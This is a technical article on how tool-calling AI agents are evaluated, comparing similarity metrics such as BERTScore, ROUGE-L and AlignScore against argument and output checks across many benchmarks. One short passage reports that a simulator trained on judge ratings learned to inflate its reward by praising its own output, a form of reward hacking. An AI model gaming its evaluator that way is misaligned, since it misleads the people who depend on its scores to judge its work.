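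Idf weighting helps somewhat. If every reference is a call to create_event, the tool name and required keys such as "start" occur in all of them, so these tokens get zero weight. If 30 of the 40 tokens get zero weight and the other 10 have equal weights, the score for the call with the wrong token falls from 0.99 to 0.96.

In a benchmark with many tools, the effect is smaller. If 20 of 100 references contain the key "attendees", its weight is log(101/21) = 1.57, while a token that occurs in one reference has a weight of log(101/2) = 3.92. The key still has 40% of the weight of a rare value. Computing the weights separately for each tool would fix this, but a tool often has too few references for reliable weights. Scoring the values without their keys has the same benefit and needs no weights.

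Whole-call scoring is also weak when two parameters hold similar kinds of values. Suppose an agent making a bank transfer swaps the values of from_account and to_account. The wrong call contains the same words as the reference, so BERTScore can match each token with an identical one elsewhere in the string. The score drops only because the surrounding words affect each token's embedding. Comparing the values by parameter name shows that both are wrong.

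*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) embeds whole calls, mainly to pair the agent's calls with reference calls. Its tasks start from an image and require tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. The references contain 1,337 calls in 211 recorded solutions. The benchmark writes each call's tool name and arguments as one string in a standard form, so that the order of items in a set has no effect. It embeds the string with a Sentence Transformers encoder and computes the cosine between every reference call and every agent call to the same tool. It then pairs the calls with the Hungarian algorithm and discards pairs with a similarity below 0.6.

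The remaining pairs determine recall and precision. A pair at 0.65 counts as much as a perfect one, so high recall does not mean that the arguments were right. Large differences lower the similarity, as in one example of a poor match, where a drug lookup for "spironolactone" is paired with one for "Urinary system drugs". But a single wrong character in a date or an address, as in candidates B and C, would probably leave a pair well above 0.6.

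A separate score, Argument Similarity, is meant to measure the arguments. Its formula averages the cosines of all pairs at 0.8 or above, so the score cannot be below 0.8 if any such pairs exist. But the published value for GPT-5, the best model, is 0.583. The researchers probably multiplied the average by recall, as they say they did for three other scores. Dividing GPT-5's 0.583 by its recall of 0.627 gives 0.93, and for all 14 models the result lies between 0.84 and 0.97. If so, the published figure mostly reflects how many calls the agent found, and 0.583 does not indicate poor arguments.

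The pairing also doesn't depend on when a call happened, so an agent that makes a wrong call and later corrects it keeps its full recall and loses only precision. GPT-5 made about 15 calls per task, compared with an average of about six in the references, and its precision was 0.264. Extra searches only use more resources, but a wrong invitation or payment can do harm, so an evaluator of those calls would also need something like Farn and Shin's count of incorrect actions.

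### Thresholds and partial credit for text

Benchmarks that score parameters one by one differ in how they handle free text. ToolTalk, Farn and Shin's benchmark from 2023, embeds a message body or event description with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and passes it if its cosine similarity with the reference is above 0.9. This limits dilution to the text of one value and gives a clear pass or fail. However, the encoder is a questionable choice because, unless it had extra training for comparing texts, it probably has the weakness that Reimers and Gurevych found in BERT.

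ToolTalk uses the threshold only for tools that act on the world. For search tools, it ignores the arguments and compares the results of the two calls, so a differently worded query passes if it returns the same records.

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit instead. The benchmark has 109 human-written conversations, with 506 points at which the agent should call one or more tools. It scores string values with AlignScore, which estimates whether one text supports another, and requires everything else to match exactly.

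*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes AlignScore as a RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim, from tasks such as detecting paraphrases and checking facts. The software splits the context into chunks of about 350 tokens and the claim into sentences. It computes the probability that each chunk supports each sentence, keeps the highest probability for each sentence, and averages these to get the score.

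Some of AlignScore's training pairs are labelled "contradict", so it has a better basis than a plain cosine for rejecting candidate D. But it was designed to check summaries against their sources, so it tests only whether the context supports the claim, not the reverse. If the reference is the context, an agent that leaves out "revised Q4" may get a high score, because "Bring the revised Q4 figures" supports "Bring the figures". If the reference is the claim, an agent that adds details can also get a high score.

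Wang and colleagues also found that AlignScore handles small changes to numbers and names badly. A sentence giving the height of a mountain range as "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same sentence with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. Misspelling "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze" still gave 0.97. In a tool call, these problems would fail a correct amount written without a comma and could pass a wrong name like the one in candidate C. Wang and colleagues trained a new model on about a tenth of the data, including examples with altered names and numbers. The new model scored "2000 ft" at 0.86 and the misspelled name at 0.44, so better training data can reduce both problems.

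Because CONFETTI gives partial credit, its scores are hard to interpret as the share of correct calls. The best model, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored 40.91%, but that score can include credit for calls with a partly correct string.

The problem grows when a request needs several calls in a row, because the score for the chain is the product of the scores for the calls. Four calls with 0.9 each give

$$0.9^4 = 0.66$$

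Multiplying the scores of four calls at 0.9 each gives about 0.66. If each 0.9 comes from a harmless rewording, the agent loses a third of the score without having made a mistake. Three perfect calls and one at 0.66 give the same product, although that one call may be wrong. If each call is scored as pass (1) or fail (0) instead, the product is 1 when all calls pass and 0 otherwise, which is easier to interpret.

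Alkhouli and colleagues report low scores for chains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on chains of two calls, at 21.46%, and most models scored below 15%. The agent received the correct earlier calls and their results before making the next one, so errors did not carry over from one call to the next. The multiplication can still lower these scores when a string is correct but reworded.

*From Text to Voice* reuses this scoring for agents that take spoken requests. Each model receives the requests both as text and as synthetic speech. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's score fell from 73.0 on text to 70.4 on speech, GPT-Realtime-1.5's from 64.0 to 59.2, and Qwen3-Omni's from 62.2 to 60.4.

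The same research counts the cases in which a model matched the reference call exactly from text but failed from speech. Qwen3-Omni's average score fell the least, but it had the most of these failures, with 329 against 254 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 229 for Gemini. This may be partly because the average gives partial credit for nearly right strings, and possibly also because it includes cases in which speech led to a better call than text. Wrong argument values were the largest group of failures for all three models, at 39.5% to 57.2%. Many of these were probably misheard words, and AlignScore's high score for "Mari Louze" suggests that it is a weak check on misheard names.

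### What a word-overlap fallback adds

*UniToolCall* reports accuracy with and without its fallback, which accepts a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7. Comparing the two shows how much a lenient text score changes the results. In the table, "strict" requires exact arguments and "flexible" includes the fallback. Single-turn conversations contain one user request, and multi-hop requests need several calls.

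| Model | Strict, single-turn (%) | Flexible, single-turn (%) | Strict, multi-hop (%) | Flexible, multi-hop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.3 | 50.5 | 69.3 | 78.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 30.3 | 47.9 | 74.1 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.9 | 47.4 | 61.3 | 72.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 26.5 | 42.0 | 69.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 26.3 | 41.5 | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.9 | 36.3 | 54.3 | 60.9 |

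Newer models have replaced most of these, but the differences between the columns are still informative. On single-turn conversations, the fallback adds 13 to 20 points, and 40% of Gemini's passing calls pass only because of word overlap, compared with 12% on multi-hop requests. Gemini and Claude tie on the strict measure, but Gemini leads by 2.6 points on the flexible one.

This lead does not show that Gemini fills in parameters better, because a call to the wrong tool also counts as a failure in both columns. Gemini chose the right tool for 70.9% of its calls, against 62.7% for Claude. Dividing flexible accuracy by these figures reverses the order, giving about 76% for Claude and 71% for Gemini. This calculation is rough because the published numbers are averages over conversations.

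The fallback accepts some errors as well as correct rewordings, because ROUGE-L only counts shared words. If the agent writes 900 instead of 500 in "Transfer 500 euros to Anna Schmidt", five of the six words still match, and the score is 5/6, or 0.83. In general, a text of *n* words with one word replaced scores (*n* − 1)/*n*. Any text of four or more words therefore passes the 0.7 threshold with one wrong word, even if that word is the amount.

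The strictness of the fallback also depends on the text it receives. If the tool has separate parameters for the amount, currency and recipient, comparing "900" with "500" gives 0. If the evaluator joins all the arguments into "amount 900 currency euros recipient Anna Schmidt", six of the seven words match the reference and the call passes with 0.86, because the matching words dilute the error as they do in the whole-call BERTScore.

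Neither accuracy figure covers dates. The source benchmarks differ on whether an agent should turn "tomorrow" into a date, so *UniToolCall* leaves out every tool whose schema mentions a date, a time or a duration. It would therefore exclude create_event, so errors like the one in candidate B don't affect its results.

Lenient scoring matters even more when developers also use the score for training. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* uses the same function to reward the model during training and to evaluate it afterwards, and this function requires values to match exactly after light normalization. If it accepted a ROUGE-L of 0.7, a model could earn the full reward for transferring the wrong amount, and the evaluation would also score that call as correct.

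### BERTScore on the arguments themselves

Three searches of research preprints found no evaluation that reports BERTScore for the arguments of tool calls. Some may exist elsewhere, but the practice is evidently uncommon. The designs above use AlignScore, ROUGE-L, edit distance, or cosine similarity between whole texts or calls, so their results are not evidence about BERTScore.

Research on tools also uses similar scores for other purposes, which are easy to confuse with scoring the parameters of a call. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests whether agents can write new tools. It embeds each tool's name and parameter schema as one string, pairs the agent's tools with reference tools, and computes F1 from the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. This score measures whether the agent has defined the right parameters and doesn't involve any calls with actual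 values.

The closest use of BERTScore is in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024), which tests whether agents still succeed when a user words a request differently. A language model shortened or lengthened the requests, and BERTScore served to check that they had kept their meaning. For one set of requests, the results were:

| Rewriting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
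| Shortened | 0.767 | 0.858 | 0.810 |
| Lengthened | 0.827 | 0.762 | 0.792 |

These values look reversed, because a shortened request should have the lower recall and a lengthened one the lower precision. The original request was most likely passed as the candidate and the rewritten one as the reference, which swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. With tool calls, the same mistake would make an agent that invents instructions look like one that omits them. Scoring one pair with an obvious omission before the full run is enough to detect it.

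An evaluator can still use BERTScore in the six-step procedure, as the comparison for title and notes. The evaluator should give it only the argument's value, without the key or the rest of the call. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 from *UniToolCall* and ToolTalk do not suit unscaled BERTScores, which cluster near the top of the range. At 0.7, almost any English sentence would be accepted as the note to Anna.

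## Scoring what the tool returns

Comparing arguments shows what the agent asked for. Many evaluations also score an output, but they use that word for three different comparisons, and only one of them tests the agent's call directly:

| Text being scored | Reference | What the score can show about the call |
|---|---|---|
| The output of the agent's call | The output of the reference call | Whether the two calls had the same result |
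| A simulated tool's response | The real tool's response to the same call | Nothing, because both tools received the same call; it shows whether the simulator is a fair substitute |
| The agent's written answer | A reference answer | Little, because the answer also depends on how the agent reads and words the result |

### The outputs of two calls

A tool call can be counted as correct even if its arguments differ from the reference, as long as it returns the same output. For example, a hotel search might leave out the number of adults when the reference call states the default. Comparing outputs allows for all such variants without anyone having to list them, which is why ToolTalk scores its search tools only on their results.

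But a wrong call can also return the reference output by chance. Suppose the user wants a hotel for 14 December and the agent searches for 15 December. If every hotel is full on both nights, both searches return an empty list and the wrong call passes. The same can happen with tools that have few possible outputs. If a tool only reports whether a room is free, and half of all dates are free, a call with the wrong date returns the reference value half the time. An evaluator can avoid most of these false matches by choosing tasks whose reference output is long and distinctive, and by also comparing the arguments when the output is empty or a yes or no.

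Tools that change something need a different comparison. If create_event returns only "Event created", candidates B, C, D and E all produce the same output as the reference call, although all four are wrong. If it also returns an ID for the new event, even a perfect call fails an exact comparison, because every event gets a different ID. The evaluator should look at the calendar instead. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this for 73 tools and 753 annotated calls. It resets the databases before each evaluation and counts a call as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returns the same result. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) simulates apps such as Slack and Instagram. It extracts what the agent created, updated or deleted, and a model judge uses those changes to decide whether the agent completed the step.

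Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *T1-BENCH*, combine exact output matching with a check of the arguments. A language model plays a customer who wants to book flights, hotels or restaurants, and the agent has 76 tools that run on fixed data. A script runs every reference call and looks for an identical output anywhere in the conversation. The output score is the share of reference calls for which it finds one. A conversation passes only if this share is 100% and the agent also has perfect recall on the reference tools and their parameters. Results for four of the 12 models were:

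| Model | Recall on parameters (%) | Outputs reproduced (%) | Passes at least one of three runs (%) | Passes all three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.5 | 82.9 | 61.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.8 | 68.9 | 37.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 62.8 | 50.7 | 20.4 | 7.2 |

All 12 models have a lower output score than parameter recall. This is probably because a call with one wrong parameter out of five still has a recall of 80%, but its output usually doesn't match at all.

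The pass rule catches the accidental match between empty lists, because the wrong date lowers parameter recall. But it also removes the main advantage of comparing outputs. An agent that leaves out a default value fails if the reference call includes it, even though both calls return the same hotels. And because the rule uses only recall, an agent that makes all the right bookings plus an unwanted one can still pass.

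For tools that only look things up, it makes more sense to pass any call whose output equals a distinctive reference output, whatever its arguments were. Reporting the argument score separately still shows how often the agent got the same result with different arguments.

### Outputs that change between runs

Exact output matching works in T1-Bench because the data never changes, but many real tools return something different each day. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built training and test tasks from 993 tools on 240 public servers. They found that weather and stock tools return different outputs for the same input over time, and that some tools, such as fortune tellers, return a random output on every call. A correct call to such a tool today will not match a reference output recorded last week.

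Text similarity doesn't solve this. Weather reports for Berlin on different days share keys, units and much of their wording, but so do reports for Berlin and Hamburg on the same day. A threshold low enough to accept tomorrow's report for Berlin will probably also accept the one for Hamburg, even though the agent only gets that report by asking about the wrong city.

Sometimes only a few fields change, such as timestamps and generated IDs, and the evaluator can treat those separately. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a checker that does this when comparing a simulated web service with the real one. It first checks that the two responses have the same status codes, keys, data types and structure. If they do, it compares their values. For example, numbers must be equal up to the service's own rounding, and fields that differ on every run are exempt. The same rules would suit the output of create_event,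 where the title and start time have to match but the event ID does not.

If the main content changes over time, the evaluator can run the reference call at the same moment as the agent's call. This works for a weather tool, but not for a tool that returns random output. Freezing the data makes the results easier to reproduce. Li and colleagues recorded the results of every search in their test dialogues at one point in time and wrote them into the tool.

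Lu and colleagues do this on a larger scale, with a simulator that stores every call they made to the real tools together with its response. If the agent's call is identical to a stored one, the simulator returns the stored response. If it is merely similar, a language model decides what to do. It returns the stored response if the two calls mean the same, for example if they differ only in the plural of a search term. It writes a new response if they differ in a minor detail, such as asking for CSV where the stored call asked for JSON. Otherwise the agent gets an error. Over 124,765 calls, the outcomes were:

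| What the agent received | Share of calls (%) |
|---|---|
| Stored response, identical call | 33.1 |
| Stored response, equivalent call | 18.4 |
| Newly written response | 13.8 |
| Error | 34.7 |

Exact copies of real outputs made up 78.9% of the responses that were not errors. But about a third of the calls returned an error, whether or not the real tool would have accepted them. The researchers argue that calls far from the stored ones are unlikely to be needed, since each task was written around a known series of calls. That is reasonable for training, but an evaluation that relies on it can fail an agent that solves the task correctly with different calls.

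In successful runs, 75.8% of the agent's calls exactly matched the reference calls, while in failed runs 66.8% deviated from the stored calls in a major way. The researchers use these figures to show that the simulator doesn't give away answers. The figures are weak evidence that agents need the reference calls to succeed, because the simulator rejects calls that differ too much.

### A simulated tool and the real one

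Research on tool outputs uses text similarity most often to check whether a simulator's responses resemble those of the real tools. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 95,000 requests and responses to imitate more than 7,000 online tools. They then sent the same requests to the real tools and to several simulators, and compared the responses using BLEU and the cosine similarity between embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. A model judge separately rated each response from 1 to 10 on how well it followed the tool's documentation and the request.

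For tools that were not in the training data, the results were as follows, with BLEU and cosine multiplied by 100:

| Simulator | BLEU, successful calls | Cosine, successful calls | Judge, successful calls | BLEU, failed calls | Cosine, failed calls | Judge, failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorAPI | 35.6 | 69.9 | 6.86 | 89.9 | 94.1 | 8.28 |
| o1-preview | 19.2 | 65.6 | 7.67 | 8.4 | 37.2 | 1.81 |
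| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 63.1 | 5.93 | 10.7 | 36.0 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 49.6 | 1.27 | 11.2 | 43.7 | 1.86 |

On tools from the training data, MirrorAPI's cosine was between 88.7 and 94.2.

The cosine is hard to interpret on successful calls. Llama's responses scored near the bottom of the judge's scale but still had an average cosine of 0.50, only 0.20 below MirrorAPI's. The judge also rated o1-preview above MirrorAPI, although MirrorAPI ranked first on both similarity scores. The judge and the similarity scores can disagree because a response can fit the documentation and the request perfectly while containing different data from the real one. An evaluator who needs the real data should trust the comparison with the real response, while one who only needs a plausible environment can give more weight to the judge.

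Whether a call succeeded is often what matters most to an agent. Wang and colleagues replayed 50 recorded calls to the workplace app Lark, half of which had failed, after restoring the data that the app held at the time. A simulator based on recorded calls agreed with the real app on success or failure in 94% of cases, compared with 58% for one based only on the documentation. Their BLEU scores were 0.74 and 0.23, respectively. The BLEU scores rank the simulators in the same order, but the agreement rate directly shows how often each would have misled an agent, which was on three of the 50 calls for the better simulator.

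Some differences in wording also have harmless causes. In *SynthTools* (2025), simulated responses matched those of an existing benchmark's tools in 151 of 161 calls, and the rest differed mainly in the order of checks. For example, a simulator may report an invalid parameter when the original tool would first report a missing login. The call fails either way, though the agent may try to fix the parameter before logging in.

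Another test is whether the simulator changes the result of an evaluation. *Gecko* (2026) gave a model judge records of agents working with real or simulated tools. The judge recognized 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and it recognized 87.5% of the failures with both. With simulated tools, it therefore rejected more of the successful runs but did not accept more of the failed ones. Guo and colleagues ran agents on 158 requests. The agents' results with MirrorAPI were close to their results with the real tools, but they were much worse when GPT-4o simulated the tools.

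### Splitting one similarity score into several

A single cosine mixes together whether a response has the right form and whether its content is true. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) scores them separately. It presents language models that simulate seven kinds of environment, including tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. A model judge sees the real output next to the simulated one and rates five things from 1 to 5:

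- **Format:** does the output follow the conventions of the tool, such as its JSON schema?
- **Factuality:** are the stated facts correct?
- **Consistency:** does the output agree with itself and with earlier turns?
- **Realism:** does it resemble the real tool in style and in the values it returns?
- **Quality:** is it complete without being padded?

The judge requires an exact match for file contents that the agent has written and for the results of calculations. Version numbers of preinstalled software, timestamps and process IDs only have to be plausible.

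Three judge models all rated the simulated outputs highest for format and consistency and lowest for factuality, a difference that a single similarity score would hide. The best simulator scored 70.1 out of 100 for Model Context Protocol tools but only 37.8 for web search, where the content changes constantly.

The judges also ranked the simulators in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The researchers attribute this to the real output, which lets the judges compare facts instead of judging quality. But when the researchers used the ratings as a training reward, the simulator learned to raise its score by praising its own output. They countered this partly by mixing in rule-based checks, which the praise cannot influence.

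The same division would work for comparing the agent's call with the reference call. An evaluator could immediately see whether two outputs differ in a price or only in their layout.

### BERTScore on raw outputs

A search of research preprints found no evaluation that applies BERTScore to raw tool outputs. Two evaluations come close. Guo and colleagues cite the BERTScore paper for their cosine similarity, but they compare one embedding per response instead of matching tokens, so the result is an STS score. Xia and colleagues test whether agents can write new tools. They embed tool inputs together with their outputs, but only to find near-duplicate unit tests, which they merge if the cosine similarity is above 0.9.

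It is still possible to work out how BERTScore would behave. Suppose a tool returns a calendar entry, and the reference output has 40 tokens. One candidate output breaks off after the first 20. Another contains all 40 and adds 20 more, such as a time zone and the name of the person who created the entry. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a token scores 1.0 if the other text contains it and 0.6 if not:

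| Candidate output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, 20 tokens | 20 / 20 = 1.00 | (20 + 20 × 0.6) / 40 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Padded, 60 tokens | (40 + 20 × 0.6) / 60 = 0.87 | 40 / 40 = 1.00 | 0.93 |

Truncation lowers recall and padding lowers precision. In real JSON the drop in recall would be smaller, because many of the missing tokens are quotation marks, colons and brackets, which have close matches elsewhere in the text. If half the record is missing and half of the 20 missing tokens are punctuation that matches at 1.0, recall is still 0.90.

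Comparing precision and recall can help identify a mistake in the call. If the user asked for hotels under 100 euros and the agent left out the price limit, the output contains all the reference hotels and many expensive ones, so recall is high and precision is low. If the agent added a filter that nobody asked for, such as free parking, some reference hotels are missing, so recall is low and precision is high. But extra metadata also lowers precision, so the score alone isn't enough to tell a missing filter from a harmless new field.

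Long outputs are a more serious problem. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a simulated output typically has a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, while BERTScore with RoBERTa reads only the first 510. Suppose a hotel search returns 50 hotels with 60 tokens each, or 3,000 tokens. BERTScore reads only the first eight hotels and part of the ninth. If the agent's search returned only the first ten hotels, the two texts are the same up to the cut-off and the score is a perfect 1.0, although 40 hotels are missing. If one list is sorted by price and the other by rating, the first 510 tokens may describe different hotels, which lowers the score even though both full lists contain the same hotels.

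Encoders for STS also have an input limit, which Sentence Transformers stores in `max_seq_length`. A model that can read the whole output avoids truncation, but a single error in a long output still barely changes the score. Under the assumptions above, one wrong token among 3,000 lowers BERTScore recall by 0.4 / 3,000, or about 0.0001. That change is too small to reveal the mistake, even if the token is the price of the hotel the user wants to book.

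It is better to parse the JSON before comparing anything. The evaluator can then match hotels by ID, count the missing and extra ones, and compare prices as numbers and dates as dates. Text similarity is needed only for prose fields, such as descriptions or reviews, which are usually short enough for the encoder.

### The agent's written answer

BERTScore appears in research on tool use as a score for what the agent tells the user. *Granite-Function Calling Model* reports BERTScore, ROUGE-L and BLEU for 478 test cases from API-Bank and says it follows that benchmark's evaluation, but Li and colleagues used only ROUGE-L in the API-Bank paper.

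In both cases the scored text is the assistant's plain-language reply, which doesn't depend on the model's own call. API-Bank's prompt for this test includes the API request, and Granite's instruction for writing replies describes a conversation that already contains the calls and their responses. A high score therefore shows that the model can describe a given result in words similar to the annotator's.

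The published results show how little this has to do with making calls. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are of interest only for the comparison between columns. These are the results for the first level of API-Bank:

| Model | F1, tool names | F1, arguments | BERTScore, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Granite 20B | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
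| Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Gorilla was the worst of nine models at making calls but had the third-best BERTScore. Command-R tied for first on tool names and came seventh on replies. A model not in the table had the lowest BERTScore, 0.14. Raw scores from the default English model rarely fall that low, so the researchers probably rescaled their scores.

ROUGE-L has the same weakness in API-Bank's results. GPT-4 made 60.2% of its calls correctly and GPT-3.5 made 47.2%, but GPT-3.5 had the higher ROUGE-L score (0.43 versus 0.39). A model judge that rates only the quality of the conversation has this weakness too. In T1-Bench, GPT-5.4 nano reproduced about half of the reference outputs, yet its conversations averaged 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4.7 for coherence.

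Scoring the final answer is still worthwhile because the user reads it, but the calls need a separate check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code for a test that developers can run after every change to an agent. One part requires the agent to call the same tools in the same order as in an approved run. Another passes the final answer if its cosine similarity to the approved answer is above 0.85. Neither part checks the arguments, so a wrong date in create_event can fail the test only if it changes the answer enough to lower the similarity to 0.85 or less.

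Answers that report facts from a tool output allow stricter comparisons. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tests whether models can find an answer in a long tool response. Its first score is exact match, with some allowance for spacing, case, list order and rounding. Its second score also accepts a longer answer that contains the correct one. This helps when the correct answer is "14:00" and the agent gives it in a full sentence, but it also accepts a sentence that names two times, one of them wrong. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports the share of reference numbers that appear correctly in the answer, along with word overlap and separate scores for the tool calls.

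Lu and colleagues compare individual facts instead of whole sentences. Each of their tasks has an answer template with named gaps for the facts. For the budget review, the template could be "The meeting with {name} starts at {time}". A script compares the contents of the gaps with the reference values, and a model judge checks for equivalent wording only if they don't match exactly. The evaluator can then see which fact was wrong, and the surrounding words don't affect the comparison.

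## Errors the scores miss and correct calls they penalise

A similarity score can cause two kinds of mistakes. A false accept is a wrong call that passes, and a false reject is a correct call that fails. The appendix of the BERTScore paper has examples that could lead to both. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by how closely they matched their references, once by human rating and once by BERTScore. Rank 1 is the closest match. On these pairs, the two rankings disagree strongly:

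| Reference | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… lack of knowledge of the German language" | "… lack of knowledge of English" | 558 | 131 |
| "On Monday night Hungary closed its …" | "Hungary had in the night of Tuesday closed its …" | 413 | 135 |
| "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play" | "In fact, several variables play a role" | 30 | 446 |
| "Currently the majority of staff are men" | "At the moment the men predominate among the staff" | 77 | 525 |
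| "One was a man of about 5ft 11in tall" | "One of the men was about 1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 |

BERTScore ranks the two translations with a factual error in the top quarter and the three good ones in the bottom quarter, so any threshold that accepts the good ones also accepts the wrong ones. The researchers picked these pairs because the rankings disagreed, so the table doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Other studies have measured that for particular types of error.

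### Numbers and dates

Candidate B books the budget review for 15 December instead of 14 December. Only one number in the value is wrong, and BERTScore is only weakly sensitive to that kind of error. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FinNuE* by changing one number at a time in 9,227 sentences from tweets, financial news and company filings. Random changes raised or lowered the number by different amounts, giving nine variants per number. Rule-based changes included moving a date by several years, adding a decimal place and multiplying by ten. A language model then screened out implausible variants, leaving 14,651 random and 23,730 rule-based sets.

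A wrong number may barely lower the BERTScore. A sentence that reports a 2% rise in revenue scores 0.97 against the same sentence with 20%. A larger error can even score higher than a smaller one. The score between "Revenue increased by 4%" and the same sentence with 40% is 0.9764, but the score between the 3.56% and 4% versions is 0.9639.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to how BERTScore handles tokens. The tokenizer splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", so no single embedding represents the amount. Greedy matching pairs "4" with "40", which have similar embeddings. The number of tokens probably matters too, because each token in the sentence with 4% has a counterpart in the sentence with 40%, while 3.56 has two extra tokens that need a match.

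The researchers also tested whether BERTScore falls as the numerical error grows. These are the results with the model bert-base:

| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest variant scores above the farthest | 92% | 83% | 50% |
| Order of all variants of a sentence (Kendall correlation) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Smaller change scores above a larger one in a different sentence | 67% | 48% | 50% |

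BERTScore therefore responds to the size of a number, at least within one sentence. But an evaluator who passes or fails calls applies the same threshold to many different texts, and the last row shows that scores from different sentences are hardly comparable in this respect. A difference in score that ranks two variants of a sentence correctly may still be much smaller than the effect of an ordinary change in wording.

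The 48% figure may be too pessimistic. The test reads only the number and ignores its unit or scale, so "15%" and "15M" both count as 15. One of the rule-based changes rewrites "110 million" as "0.11 billion", which would count as a large change even though the amount is the same. The random changes avoid this problem, so the 67% figure is more informative.

Embeddings of whole texts have a similar weakness. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. An embedding model got an item right if it placed the question closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one. The 13 models tested averaged 54% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). Models built on LLMs averaged 56% and older encoders 51%.

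This task is harder than comparing a value with a reference, because the embedding of the question has to represent "over 15%" and not just a number. In a smaller experiment that is closer to scoring a tool call, the researchers inserted every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholder's stake and compared the embeddings for neighboring numbers. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent model built on an LLM, nearly all the cosines were close to 1. The model separated the numbers better when it embedded them without the sentence. An amount in a message to a client is therefore harder to check by similarity than the same amount in its own parameter.

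But even a value on its own can be too long for one wrong digit to matter. Suppose the tokenizer splits 2026-12-14T14:00 into nine tokens, and "15" has a similarity of 0.9 with "14". Candidate B then gets a BERTScore of

$$\frac{8 \times 1.0 + 0.9}{9} = 0.99$$

or 0.93 after rescaling with the default English baseline. Greedy matching can make this worse, because the hour in the reference is also 14. The day in the reference may find its best match in the hour of the candidate.

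### Negation and other reversals

Candidate D tells Anna not to bring the figures, yet its wording is closer to the reference than that of candidate A, which rephrases the instruction correctly. Negating an instruction adds only a word or two, while rephrasing it replaces most of the words. One measure of overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Measured against the reference, D scores 0.71 and A scores 0.2.

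Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern in short software and clinical instructions. Reversed instructions had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while full rewrites that kept the meaning averaged about 0.06. Frias then audited a component of an agent system that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps the original meaning. The component raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two instructions' embeddings falls below 0.60.

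The component missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. A stricter cut-off would not have helped much, because the scores of the harmful edits (0.832 to 0.9997) overlapped with those of the 15 faithful rewrites (0.869 to 0.993).

The audit also shows which edits are hardest to detect. It uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct text scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the wrong text usually scores higher. On two sets of instructions, the results were:

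| Edit | AUC, development set | AUC, separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Here, the scores handled changed quantities and weakened obligations worse than negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings. In the development set, every instruction with "should" in place of "must" scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

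The better encoders do register negation, but differences in wording affect their scores more. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap. The two best of nine encoder setups then reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the setup in the audited component stayed near chance. An evaluator can't count on equal overlap in practice, because an agent may write a correct message in completely different words or a wrong one that nearly matches the reference. The exact values are uncertain because the study used only ten pairs per condition and one annotator.

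BERTScore can score an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning almost as high as one that doesn't, even when both change the same number of words. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, Saadany and Orăsan (2021) edited 100 restaurant reviews. In "But the staff was so horrible to us", they changed "horrible" to "nice" in one version and "us" to "him" in another. The edits that reversed the opinion had an average BERTScore of 0.85, at most 0.03 below the edits that left it intact. They attribute this to opposites such as "great" and "terrible" having similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts.

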